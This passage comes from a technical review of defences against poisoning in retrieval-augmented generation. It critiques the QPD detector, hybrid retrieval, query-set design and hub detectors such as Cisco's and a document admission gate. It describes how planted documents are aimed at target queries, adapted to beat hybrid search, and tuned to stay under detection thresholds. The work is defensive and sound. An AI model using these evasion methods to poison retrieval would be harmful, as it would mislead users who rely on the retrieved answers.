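The keyword results on Stack Exchange appear in two tables that cannot both be right. In one, Thornton reports a recall of 66.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 68 false alarms. With six planted documents, that means four were found, for an F1 of 8/(6 + 72), or 0.10. With 18, it means 12 were found, for an F1 of 0.24. The best F1 in the other table is 0.010, at least ten times lower. At the same recall, an F1 of 0.010 would require nearly 800 false alarms with six planted documents, or more than 2,300 with 18. One of the tables must be wrong, which also makes QPD's figures less reliable, since they come from the same tables.

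QPD's success on Wikipedia is also hard to reconcile with the stealth results. The planted documents there came up for so many benign queries that, as calculated earlier, their scores could not exceed about 0.5 to 0.67. Any clean article retrieved by one sensitive query and no benign ones would score higher than they do, and about ten such articles would use up the false-positive allowance before the detector flagged any planted documents.

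A different set of benign queries could explain this. If the detector used a broad set, like the 100 logged queries in Thornton's repository example, instead of the stealth test's five per scenario, those queries would seldom retrieve a page about bypassing logins, and the planted documents could score close to 1. Whether the same documents looked dormant or conspicuous, and so how well QPD performed, would then depend heavily on which queries the operator chose to represent ordinary use.

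A very small set of sensitive queries could also have kept false alarms down. If the detector used only the three target queries, their top-10 results would include at most 30 clean articles. Flagging all 30 would still give a false-positive rate of only 0.03%.

### Why the security forum was harder

Keyword detection fails on the forum because words such as "bypass" and "injection", which are rare in Wikipedia, are common in security posts. Thornton calls this "keyword camouflage". QPD has a similar problem, because the forum's many genuine posts about bypassing a login system can score as high as the poisoned ones.

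The planted documents also had more competition on the forum, and many were never retrieved. In a larger test there, with 50 attacks and only the top five results counted, both planted documents were retrieved for the target query in 19 attacks, only one in 17, and neither in 14. Since only 55 of the 100 planted documents were retrieved, a scan using exactly those target queries could not have found more than 55% of them at any threshold.

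Planted documents that stay out of the results do no harm for those queries, so counting them as misses makes the detector look worse than it is. Recall among planted documents that reach the top-k would be a better measure. False alarms on genuine posts, however, are a real weakness of the score and take up reviewers' time. Thornton's figures don't separate the effect of counting unretrieved documents as misses from the effect of false alarms, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.632 to 0.171 reflects a worse detector.

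### The holdout test

Thornton split the data into training and test halves to check that the detector had not merely fitted one particular set of documents. QPD's performance differed between the halves by less than 0.01 on Wikipedia and by 0.000 on Stack Exchange. This is some evidence that the threshold was not specific to the documents in one half. The Stack Exchange result is weak evidence if that forum really contained only six planted documents, since each half would then have about three, and recall on three documents can take only four values.

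The test does not measure how well the score detects new kinds of attack, because the same method produced the poison in both halves and the study has only three scenarios. A more demanding test would leave out a whole scenario when choosing the sensitive queries and the threshold. For example, the researcher could choose them using the login and database attacks, then test whether the score finds the documents that override a model's instructions. Thornton also does not list the sensitive queries used for the detection results. If they included the attackers' target queries, the test assumed that a defender could guess those queries exactly.

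### Hybrid retrieval as a competing defence

Thornton recommends QPD only as a supplement to hybrid retrieval, which can keep a poisoned document out of the results if the document matches few of the query's words. Suppose a planted document has an embedding score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1, and a genuine post has scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The planted document ranks first in pure embedding search. With a weight α of 0.7 on the embedding score and 0.3 on the keyword score, the planted document totals 0.73 and the genuine post totals 0.81, so the genuine post ranks first.

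In the 50 forum attacks, co-retrieval fell from 38% (19 pairs) to zero at all three hybrid settings (α of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). Adding keywords to the planted documents did not help the attacker in any of 25 variations. The paper is inconsistent in some details, giving 31 stealthy attacks in one table and 24 in another for the same run, but the fall in co-retrieval is far too large to be chance.

However, zero co-retrieval means only that the two documents in a pair never appeared together. The trigger could still do damage alone, and the study doesn't report how often either document appeared alone under hybrid retrieval. With pure embedding search, at least one of the two appeared in 72% of attacks.

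Attacks adapted to hybrid retrieval still met both conditions in 20% to 44% of trials. Thornton says hybrid retrieval still makes attacks harder, comparing this range with 38% for the original attacks against pure embedding search, but the 38% doesn't include the stealth condition. With it, the original attacks succeeded only 6% of the time, so the adapted attacks did better even though they faced the stronger defence. This comparison is rough because the adapted attacks ran on the 2,000-document sample.

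The adapted attacks also cast doubt on Thornton's advice to set α at 0.5 or below. They succeeded in 5 of 25 trials at α = 0.7, 9 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.3, so they did best where keywords counted most, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The original attacks failed at all three settings, so they give no reason to prefer a lower α either.

QPD might catch some of the attacks that get past hybrid retrieval, but Thornton reports no detection results for the adapted attacks. On average, 39% to 54% of benign queries retrieved the adapted attacks' documents. At those rates, a document that every sensitive query retrieved would score between 0.65 and 0.72, about the same as the genuine security overview in the earlier worked example. The stealthier attacks would score higher and be easier to flag.

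Other studies suggest that hybrid retrieval does little against poison that closely resembles the query. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) used a different attack, tuned to embedding search, and planted one document for each of 3,452 questions in a corpus of 361,000 passages. The planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions with embedding search and 79.2% with hybrid search. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each document together, reduced this to 67.3%, and tuning the attack against both defences raised it to 71.6%.

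In the stress test by Sung and colleagues, hybrid search was no safer than BM25 or the embedding method alone. On the medical collection NFCorpus, planted documents reached the top ten for 91% of queries with hybrid search, 88% with BM25 and 82% with the embedding method. These documents contained the full query, so they matched it on both words and meaning.

Keyword search can be more vulnerable to poisoning than embedding search. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 RAG configurations with fluent passages that opened by restating the question. On average, BM25 keyword search put poison in the top results about 4 percentage points more often than embedding search did. The study did not test hybrid retrieval, but the result suggests that giving BM25 more weight would not help against this kind of poison.

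In two other studies, attacks generally worked less well against BM25 than against embedding search. *RAGuard* (2026) used a language model to change the meaning of genuine documents while keeping most of their keywords. These attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against BM25, compared with 3% to 10% against embedding search without special training. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), one attack accounted for nearly all of the difference.

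The benefit of hybrid retrieval therefore seems to depend on how the attacker writes the document. Hybrid retrieval worked very well against Thornton's original poison, which was tuned to embeddings and shared few words with the query, but an attacker who can guess the question can include its words.

### Replication

No independent replication of QPD has turned up, and it has so far been tested only on poison that its inventor made. It is not among the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey or the seven published defences they reimplemented. Their experiments show why a replication should use poison written differently. The standard PoisonedRAG attack puts the target question at the start of each planted passage. When they deleted only that question, the share of poison that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. That filter relies on the text of documents, so QPD may not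 fail in the same way.

Anyone repeating the original test would also have to reconstruct parts of it. Thornton's repository includes code for QPD and results from the language-model tests, the vendor study and the later attack experiments. Its file list includes neither results from the detection tests nor the script that its instructions name for running them. A table with each planted document's sensitive hits, benign hits and score would resolve most of the contradictions above.

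## Choosing the benign and sensitive queries

Changing either query set can change a document's QPD even if the document, the corpus and the retriever stay the same. The defender chooses the sensitive queries based on guesses about what attackers want to corrupt, and the benign queries based on assumptions about what users normally ask.

*Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* compared retrievability scores from real queries in AOL's search log with scores from four sets of simulated queries, using BM25 on news, web and Wikipedia collections. The scores varied substantially between query sets on every collection. QPD combines two such scores, usually from far fewer queries. In the earlier example, the obscure page D scored 1 because a single sensitive query returned it. If the defender had written a different query instead, D would have had no score.

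### Sources of queries

Production logs are the best evidence of ordinary use, and Thornton assumes the defender has them. Traub, Samar and colleagues (2016), in *Querylog-based assessment of retrievability bias in a large newspaper corpus*, found that simulated queries differed from real ones in how often terms and names occurred, and that this affected the retrievability results. Jahani (2024), in *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content*, argues that only real queries show what users retrieve. But common questions dominate a log, while an attacker may target a question that users ask once a year. Logs also contain some sensitive questions, and perhaps the attacker's own test queries, so a defender who labels a whole sample "benign" will mislabel them.

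Hand-written questions can cover subjects that no user has asked about yet, but only those the writer thinks of. The writer may also imagine an attacker asking, when the victim of a poisoned document is often an ordinary user with an ordinary question, such as who runs OpenAI in the PoisonedRAG example. Thornton's repository suggests "domain-specific attack patterns" as sensitive queries, and the target queries in the tests, such as how to bypass a company's login system, sound like an attacker's questions. It is probably better to start from answers that would do damage if false, such as a supplier's bank details or a drug dose, and write down how staff would ask for them.

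A language model can produce hundreds of queries in minutes, but they don't read like users' queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that real queries are shorter. In one public test collection, the most frequent word was "what" in real queries and "the" in synthetic ones. In the stress test by Sung and colleagues, knowing two random words was enough for 39.5% of long SciFact queries, and the overall figure implies a rate of about 64% for the shorter ones. Long synthetic queries could therefore miss poison that users' shorter queries would retrieve.

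A model that reads a document before writing a query for it may also include terms from the answer that a real user wouldn't know. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) calls this answer-side intrusion, and it makes the source document too easy to retrieve. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 synthetic queries with 322 authentic ones in a case study of a university chatbot. It recommends treating a good synthetic set as a test of coverage and not as a sample of real traffic, which makes synthetic queries better suited to the sensitive set than to the benign one.

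Benchmark questions are free and make studies easier to compare, but they have little to do with a particular company's documents. If the corpus has no answer to a question, the retriever still returns the k nearest documents, and those hits are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use. Researchers may also pick benchmark questions for reasons unrelated to realism. Pereira and colleagues used 100 pairs of similar questions from two benchmarks so that they could compare the benchmarks cleanly, and they say that the selection doesn't represent either benchmark as a whole.

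Finally, the defender can group the corpus's embeddings into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a query. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) uses cluster centres alongside random documents and real queries. Cluster centres spread the scan across the corpus, but they reflect the documents' topics, which may differ from what users ask about. A centre is also a vector with no text, so it can't be used for the keyword half of a hybrid search, and somebody has to read nearby documents to decide whether it counts as sensitive.

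| Source | Cost | Privacy or secrecy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Low once the system has users, but someone must sort them | Queries can identify users and reveal their health or finances |
| Hand-written questions | Expert time for every topic | A leaked list shows attackers which topics to avoid |
| Model-written questions | Low, plus time for checking | Confidential documents may go to an outside model provider |
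| Benchmark questions | Almost none | No user data, but attackers can read them too |
| Cluster centres | Computing time, plus time for labelling | No user data |

Query logs are hard to anonymize. AOL replaced user names with numbers before it released its log in 2006, but reporters still identified a user from her searches. A defender could delete personal names from the queries, but this would make the log less realistic, because names are one of the things that distinguish real queries from simulated ones. It is safer to run the scan inside the system that already holds the log and export only each document's hit counts.

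No single source of queries is good enough for both sets. A reasonable approach is to sample the benign set from logged queries, write the sensitive set by hand, and have a model suggest extra wordings for a person to check.

### Leakage from the attack into the test

A test of QPD is too easy if the sensitive set contains the exact question for which the researcher wrote the poison, as may have happened in Thornton's tests. A query nearly always retrieves poison that repeats it, so the test only measures how well the score separates poison from clean documents once the defender has guessed that question, not how often a defender would guess it.

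Published test sets make this kind of leakage likely. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison that contained the target question word for word, and six others didn't publish enough detail to tell. The copied question can make a detector look much better than it is. In the experiment described earlier, deleting it also cut the published filter's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758.

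After the deletion, the target questions still retrieved 93% of the poisoned passages. This is encouraging for a detector based on retrieval, since a defender who ran those questions could still find most of the poison. But the experiment doesn't show whether similar questions would also retrieve it.

A less obvious form of leakage occurs when the attacks and the sensitive queries share vocabulary, even if no sentence is identical. This can happen when one person writes both or the same language model generates both from similar prompts. Researchers can reduce the problem by having different people write them and by finalizing the queries before anyone creates the attacks.

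### Overlap and distance between the sets

A question that appears in both sets both raises and lowers the score of any document it retrieves. Suppose two of 20 sensitive queries (10%) return a poisoned page. If no benign queries return it, the page scores 1. If five of the 100 logged benign queries are users' own versions of the target question and also return the page, its score falls to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 0.67. With ten such queries, it falls to 0.5. Poison aimed at a popular question would mislead the most people, but it is therefore also the most likely to look harmless.

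One remedy is to remove duplicates from the benign set, along with any benign query that closely resembles a sensitive one. But removing too many leaves only benign queries on entirely different subjects. If the sensitive queries are about account security and the benign ones are about holiday allowances and office parking, nearly every document on account security will score close to 1, and QPD will only detect a document's topic.

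Ordinary questions on the same topic, such as how to change the email address on an account, help with this. A general page on account security will come up for some of them, which lowers its score. But the poisoned page's score may drop too. Suppose a poisoned page comes up for a quarter of all questions on its topic, whether sensitive or benign, and for no others. It scores 1 if none of the benign queries are on that topic, 0.67 if half of them are, and 0.5 if all of them are. A genuine page with the same retrieval rates would get the same scores.

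Benign queries on the same topic as the sensitive queries can expose a poisoned document only if the sensitive queries are closer to the attacker's target question than the benign ones are. The defender therefore has to guess the question as well as the topic. One compromise is to keep two benign sets, one on the sensitive topics and one on other topics, and compute a separate score with each. A document that scores high with both sets is more suspicious than one that scores high only with the set on other topics.

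### Drift

Both query sets go out of date. When a company introduces a new payroll system, its staff start asking questions that appear in neither last year's log nor the list of sensitive topics, and an attacker can plant answers to them. Users also change their wording as they learn how the assistant responds.

Changes to the retriever also affect how often poison is retrieved. Across 432 configurations tested by Pereira and colleagues, raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance that poison appeared in the results by about 9 percentage points, and replacing BM25 with a retriever that follows links between documents lowered it by 17 points. An operator should repeat the whole scan after changing k, the embedding model or the hybrid weight, because the old scores no longer apply to the live system.

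Replacing the queries makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. The operator could keep part of each set fixed to track changes over time, replace the rest every few months, and store the query set version with every score. Keeping every query fixed would be unwise, particularly because Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, proved a limit on what any fixed set of reference queries can detect.

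### How far poison reaches beyond its target questions

A defender will rarely guess the attacker's exact question, so it matters how often other questions on the same topic retrieve the poison. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured this while studying document stores that take in new material continuously. Their main subject was a deadline after which the store hides any document it hasn't yet verified.

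The five test workloads each had 600 documents on eight topics, plus six poisoned items aimed at one topic. Each workload also had three groups of eight queries: those the poison was made for, others on the same topic, and others on different topics. A query counted as reached if any of the six poisoned items appeared in its top five results.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with artificial embeddings and then with a standard embedding model and real posts from an old collection of internet newsgroups. In the second version, the poison was English text that repeated a target query and added assertive filler, and the queries were the opening words of posts kept out of the corpus.

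| Queries | Artificial embeddings | Real text |
|---|---|---|
| Those the poison was built for | 75–100% | 75–88% |
| Others on the same topic | 12–38% | 12–38% |
| On unrelated topics | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The ranges run from the workload with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. Each group had only eight queries, so 12–38% means one to three of them. Both extremes occurred among the five workloads, so the total for each version must be between 7 and 13 of 40 queries, or about 18% to 33%. Zero hits among 40 unrelated queries is compatible with a true rate of up to almost 9%.

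The 12–38% range is a rough guide for poison aimed at particular questions. The corpus was so small that six items made up 1% of it, a far higher share than in most poisoning studies. In a corpus of millions, more genuine documents would compete for each query on the topic, and the poison would probably reach fewer queries. But Xu and colleagues did not try to make their poison reach the whole topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif did, and their planted passages came up for more than half of unseen queries on most of the models they tested. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) also describes attacks that are built for clusters of queries and carry over to unseen ones. An attacker can therefore reach more queries, but doing so also makes the poison easier to find.

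### How many queries a topic needs

Suppose each query on the right topic retrieves the poison with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n queries all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so for a 95% chance of at least one hit the defender needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.12 this gives 24 queries, and at p = 0.38 it gives 7. The table adds two other values of p and the number of queries needed for at least three hits, the minimum suggested earlier for flagging a document.

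| Chance per query (p) | Queries for at least one hit | Queries for at least three hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 124 |
| 0.12 | 24 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.38 | 7 | 15 |

These query counts are per topic. If the 20 sensitive queries in Thornton's example covered four topics with five queries each, the chance of at least one hit on a poisoned topic would be 47% at p = 0.12 and 91% at p = 0.38. Covering ten topics at p = 0.12 would take 240 queries. The searches take little compute, but writing 240 sensible questions takes time.

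The calculation is optimistic because the queries aren't independent. Xu and colleagues could predict every result for the 80 held-out queries on the attacked topics by comparing the similarity of the best poisoned item with that of the fifth-placed document, so running the same query again wouldn't change its result. Different wordings of one question will also usually succeed or fail together. If the 24 queries were six questions in four wordings each, and all four wordings always gave the same result, the chance of a hit at p = 0.12 would be 54% instead of 95%.

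The rates also apply to all six poisoned items together, and finding one doesn't reveal the other five. If the items shared the hits equally and no query returned more than one of them, each item's rate would be 2% at the lower rate. You would then need 149 queries for a 95% chance of finding a particular item.

One hit is also weak evidence that a document is poisoned. In Xu and colleagues' newsgroup test, each topic had 75 genuine posts. Running 24 queries on one topic and keeping the top five results fills 120 places, so if the topic's genuine posts filled them all, they would average 1.6 hits each. At p = 0.12, about three of the 24 queries would return poison. If each of those returned one poisoned item, the six poisoned items would average half a hit each, fewer than the genuine posts. The query counts in the table therefore show how many queries it takes to retrieve poison, which may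 be too few to distinguish it from the genuine documents on its topic.

### Testing the query sets with marker documents

A defender can measure the rate on their own corpus instead of relying on 12–38%. To do this, they plant harmless documents on topics the query writers did not know about and count how many the queries retrieve.

1. Ask someone who hasn't seen either query set to list topics on which a false answer would do damage. People from different departments, or records of past incidents, will give a more varied list.
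2. For each topic, have that person write a target question and a short marker document that answers it with harmless text. Each marker should carry a unique code so that it is easy to remove. Some markers should repeat the question's wording and others should avoid it.
3. Add the markers to a copy of the corpus and index it with the live system's settings. Check that each target question retrieves its marker, and set aside any marker that fails, since a real poisoned document with the same fault would do no harm.
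4. Run both query sets, leaving out the target questions. Record how many markers at least one sensitive query returns, how many hits each marker gets, and how its QPD compares with those of genuine documents on the same topic.

The defender should report results separately for topics that the sensitive set covers and topics that it doesn't. On covered topics, the test measures whether the set has enough questions and whether they are varied enough. On uncovered topics, Xu and colleagues' result for unrelated queries suggests that the scan will find almost nothing. The number of uncovered topics shows how incomplete the defender's list was.

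The test needs quite a few topics. If the sensitive queries reach markers on 15 of 30 topics, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 31% to 69%, and extra markers on the same topics would narrow it very little. Once the defender adds queries for the topics the scan missed, the old markers are no longer a fair test, and the next round needs new topics from someone who hasn't seen the revised list.

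## Other scores built on retrieval behaviour

QPD needs two prepared sets of queries, but related scores need only one or none. The Adversarial Hubness Detector (Habler and colleagues, released through Cisco in February 2026) looks for documents that too many queries retrieve. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) applies a similar test to each document before it enters the index. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the documents that a user's query has just retrieved. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) compares new entries in an AI agent's memory with past queries.

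| Score | What it measures | Queries it uses | Attack it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPD | Retrieval frequency on sensitive queries relative to benign ones | Two prepared sets | Poison for a question or topic the defender has guessed |
| Adversarial Hubness Detector | How often, how high and across how many subjects a document appears in results | Random documents, cluster centres and, if available, real queries | Hubs |
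| Admission gate | Share of queries whose top-k a new document would enter | A fixed set of sentinel queries | Hubs, including many that cover only one topic |
| BiRD | Whether a document, used as a query, reproduces the ranking that contained it | The user's query and each document it retrieves | Several similar documents planted for one question |
| MEMSAD | Similarity between a new entry and past queries | The agent's query history | Entries written to match questions like those in the history |

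### Hubs in high-dimensional search

QPD cancels out a document's overall popularity, which is exactly what a hub detector measures. The standard count comes from Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*. For a point x in a data set, N_k(x) is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, but the counts can be very uneven, and skewness measures this:

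skewness = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts.

Radovanović and colleagues scattered 10,000 points evenly at random and counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. With normally distributed points, the skewness reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions. Across 50 real data sets, those with more dimensions tended to have more skewed counts (a rank correlation of 0.62).

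Hubs arise because a point near the centre of the data is, on average, slightly closer to every other point. In three dimensions this hardly matters, since a point's nearest neighbours are simply the points around it. In hundreds of dimensions the distances between points become almost equal, so being slightly closer can make a central point the nearest neighbour of a great many others. The exception in these experiments was cosine similarity on normally distributed data, which produced no hubs because the points spread evenly in all directions and none is central. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports, however, that embeddings from neural networks crowd into a narrow core of the space.

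The resulting imbalance can be severe even when nobody has tampered with the corpus. *HypRAG* (2026) tested 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries. With one ordinary way of building embeddings, retrieving the top 10 passages for each of 6,980 queries left 74% of the passages unretrieved. The queries returned 69,800 results in total, so about 30% of the passages would have gone unretrieved even if no passage had appeared twice.

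An attacker can also build a hub on purpose. Habler and colleagues cite an attack on image search in which one planted item, tuned on 100 random queries, came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. Text search seems harder to exploit, since even a hundred planted passages appeared in the results for few general queries on most of the models Ben-Tov and Sharif tested.

### Cisco's hub detector

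The Adversarial Hubness Detector works in five steps:

1. It assembles the queries. The published tests used 10,000 per scan, half of them embeddings of random documents and half the centres of document clusters.
2. It retrieves the top 20 documents for each query and adds up each document's hits. Unlike in QPD, a hit counts for more if the document ranks high or lies very close to the query.
3. It converts each document's hit rate into a robust z-score, which measures how far the rate lies above that of a typical document.
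4. It sorts the queries into clusters by meaning and measures how widely the document's hits spread across them.
5. It adds random noise to the queries and searches again, to see whether the 200 most suspicious documents keep their hits.

The final score is a weighted sum, in which the z-score has a weight of 1, spread 0.3 and stability under noise 0.2.

An ordinary z-score would work badly here because a strong hub distorts the average it is compared with. The robust version uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the rates from their own median:

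z = (h − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result agree with an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. Suppose five documents have hit rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. The last document has an ordinary z-score of 2.0 but a robust z-score of 25.6. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats.

Spread is a normalized entropy. If p_c is the share of a document's hits that come from query cluster c, and there are C clusters, then

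spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

The score is 0 when all the hits come from one cluster and 1 when they are evenly divided among clusters. Planted hubs meant for every query scored 0.92, and those meant for a single topic scored 0.06. Flagging high scores therefore helps detect general hubs but not poison aimed at a single topic.

The stability test is less convincing. A hub near the centre keeps its hits when the queries shift a little, so high stability raises a document's suspicion score. But Habler and colleagues also credit the test with catching "brittle" hubs, which they made by averaging document embeddings. These hubs lost up to 68% of their hits under noise, which lowers their suspicion scores under the detector's own formula. The noise was also 15 times the default setting. If it were added to every coordinate of a 512-dimensional image embedding, the noise vector would be more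 than three times as long as the query vector.

For the main test, the researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items and measured recall within an alert budget, the share of the collection that reviewers can check. At 0.2%, or ten items, the detector found nine of the ten hubs in each collection (90% recall). At 0.4%, or 20 items, it found all ten. In a collection of financial texts, it ranked five planted hubs in the top five places. These results are good, but the samples are small, and finding nine hubs out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 55% to almost 100%.

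Hit counts accounted for most of the detector's performance. On one image collection, hit counts alone found 80% of the hubs at the 0.2% budget, and adding spread raised this to 100%. The full set of tests found 90%, so the other tests may have made the detector miss one hub, although the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers optimized the hub embeddings directly. A real attacker has to find a text or image that produces such an embedding, and the result will usually be a weaker hub that is harder to detect. Very heavy poisoning also makes detection harder because it shifts the baseline. With hit counts alone, AUROC was 1.00 on five collections when planted items made up at most 2% of the total, but at 10% it fell to 0.76 on a collection of computer code.

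Habler and colleagues tested the detector on a clean corpus of one million MS MARCO passages. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage reached 10. Planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in earlier tests, so the researchers suggest investigating any passage that scores above 10. That threshold would have produced no false alarms in this scan, whereas flagging the top-scoring 0.1% would have sent reviewers 1,000 harmless passages.

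However, this comparison uses clean scores from a million web passages and hub scores from collections 200 times smaller, so the scores may not be on the same scale. If the large scan also used 10,000 queries at top-20, it returned at most 200,000 distinct passages, and at least 80% of the passages had no hits. The median and the MAD would then both be 0, and the z-scores would depend on whatever minimum the software sets for the denominator. A better test would plant hubs among the million passages and check whether they still score above 10.

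### Checking documents before they enter the index

A hub can do damage until the next scan finds it. The gate that Pathak and Sharma published in June 2026 avoids this delay by scoring each document on arrival. For every sentinel query q_j, the system stores τ_j, the similarity of the document that currently ranks k-th. A new document d would enter that query's top-k only if it is more similar to the query than τ_j, so its score is

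h(d) = (number of sentinel queries with sim(d, q_j) > τ_j) / M

where M is the number of sentinel queries. If the score reaches a threshold θ, the gate quarantines the document for review. Scoring and updating the stored values took 0.9 milliseconds of the 29.3 needed to add a document.

The main test used 100,000 financial and biomedical documents, k = 10 and 5,571 sentinel queries, of which 500 were cluster centres and the rest were real questions. Pathak and Sharma set θ so that the gate would flag 1% of a separate random sample. They took the real questions from one half of a pool and built the hubs from the other half. The halves shared no questions but covered the same topics, which makes the test easier than one where the defender has to guess an attacker's interests.

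| Documents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Planted hubs for all queries | 100% |
| Planted hubs for one topic, main setting | 100% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews from the corpus | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages from outside the corpus | 0% |
| Natural hubs | 86% |

These planted hubs were also embeddings with no text behind them. When Pathak and Sharma turned topic hubs into strings of words, recall averaged 91% over five runs, with a low of 79%.

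The low rate for definitions and overviews is reassuring, since a general page could plausibly behave like a hub. The high rate for natural hubs follows largely from how the study defines them. Natural hubs are the 1% of documents that real queries retrieve most often, and the threshold is set to flag the top 1% of ordinary documents on nearly the same count, so the two groups were bound to overlap.

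Pathak and Sharma's figures suggest that hub scores alone can separate strong planted hubs from natural ones, although the paper concludes that hub scores alone are not enough. The gate's threshold of 0.0007 flags a document that would enter the top ten for about four or more of the 5,571 sentinels. The median natural hub would enter six, and 99% of natural hubs would enter no more than about 16, while the planted topic hubs at the main setting would enter about 370 on average. Raising the threshold to 17 sentinels would let nearly all the natural hubs through and still catch planted hubs of that strength, but it would miss more of the weak ones.

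Pathak and Sharma recommend checking the source of documents that remain ambiguous. Their study leaves out poisoned documents aimed at a single question, and they later proved that no gate of this type can reliably stop a coordinated version of that attack.

### Does scoring by topic help?

QPD is based on the assumption that a poisoned document can stand out on one subject but not on others. The two hubness studies reach different conclusions about whether examining each subject separately makes such documents easier to find.

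Chang, Habler and Narajala write in a Cisco blog post that an attacker might target a niche, such as financial advice, to avoid notice. Their detector therefore has a mode that computes hit rates separately for each topic and flags a document whose rate in one topic is far above its rate in the others. It also calculates a Gini coefficient over the topics, which is high when a document's hits are concentrated in a few of them. This coefficient is very close to QPD. If the only topics are the sensitive and benign query sets, it equals |QPD − 0.5|. It also shares QPD's weakness with small counts.

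Habler and colleagues tested topic-scoped scanning, which uses only the queries on one topic, on a collection with 15 harmless general hubs and ten planted topic hubs. A scan with all queries and a budget of ten alerts found none of the planted hubs, because all ten alerts went to harmless ones. When the researchers limited the queries to the target topic, recall rose to 100%.

The jump from 0% to 100% exaggerates the benefit. The general scan already had an AUROC of 0.995 for the planted hubs. In a collection of 5,000 items, about 25 clean items would rank above each planted one on average, so 50 alerts would probably have found most of the planted hubs. The scoped scan also started from the right topic. An operator who doesn't know the target has to scan every topic, and in the image collection with 101 food categories, ten alerts per category could add up to 1,010 alerts, a fifth of the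 collection.

Pathak and Sharma compared their gate with a version that works topic by topic. For topic t, let s_t(d) be the share of the topic's sentinel queries whose top-k the document would enter, and n_t the number of those sentinels. The score is the highest robust z-score in any topic:

z(d) = max over t of (s_t(d) − median_t) / max(1.4826 × MAD_t, 1/n_t)

The topic version found no more planted hubs than the general one on any of five embedding models. The result was the same on a second corpus of general web and encyclopedia text. On hubs made of actual words, the topic version's recall was about 6 percentage points lower. With the smallest embedding model, it also flagged 33% of the ordinary definitions and overviews.

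Their explanation is that text embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. The average query on one topic therefore points in a similar direction to the average query overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.96 depending on the model. Moving a document towards one topic's queries also moves it towards queries on other topics, so a strong hub for one topic should also be detectable with general queries.

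An experiment with topic hubs illustrates this. The researchers gradually increased a penalty, λ, for being retrieved by queries on other topics. The last column below is a rough QPD that treats the target topic as the sensitive set and all sentinels as the benign set.

| Penalty λ | Target topic's queries reached | All sentinels reached | Gate's recall | Rough QPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.82 |
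| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 93% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 7% | under 0.1% | 36% | above 0.99 |

As the attacker makes the hub quieter, it reaches far fewer of the topic's queries, down to only 7% by the time it escapes the gate more than half the time. QPD rises as the gate's score falls and is highest for the quietest hubs, so the two could complement each other. But a rare clean document with a single sensitive hit would also have a QPD of 1, and the gate study did not test QPD.

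The explanation is plausible but not well established. If the narrow cone were why topic scoring doesn't help, topic scoring should help more on models with wider cones, and it didn't. On four of the five models, the general gate already had 100% recall, so topic scoring couldn't raise it. The fifth, e5-large, is more informative because both versions caught only 58% of the topic hubs.

A simpler reason may be the low threshold. Topics with any questions had about 16 sentinel queries on average, so a hub that reaches 59% of its own topic's queries gets nine or ten hits. That is well above the roughly four hits that trigger the gate, even if the hub reaches no other query in the corpus.

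The two studies are more compatible than they appear because they used different rules for flagging documents. Cisco's general scan allowed only ten alerts, and there were 15 stronger hubs. The gate flagged every document above a low threshold, regardless of how other hubs scored. When Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's detector on their corpus with alert limits of 0.4% and 1%, both the general and topic modes found every planted hub. Topic scoring seems to matter mainly when reviewers can check very few documents or when harmless hubs fill the top of the list.

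Pathak and Sharma report an exception in a collection of COVID-19 research papers, where a topic hub could dominate its subject and still escape the general gate. The papers use a distinct vocabulary, so their embeddings lie further from the rest. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) also notes that real text embeddings form separate clusters by subject. The topic gate did even worse than the general one on the COVID-19 papers, because queries for one genuine paper in such a compact field already tend to retrieve the others, which raises the baseline.

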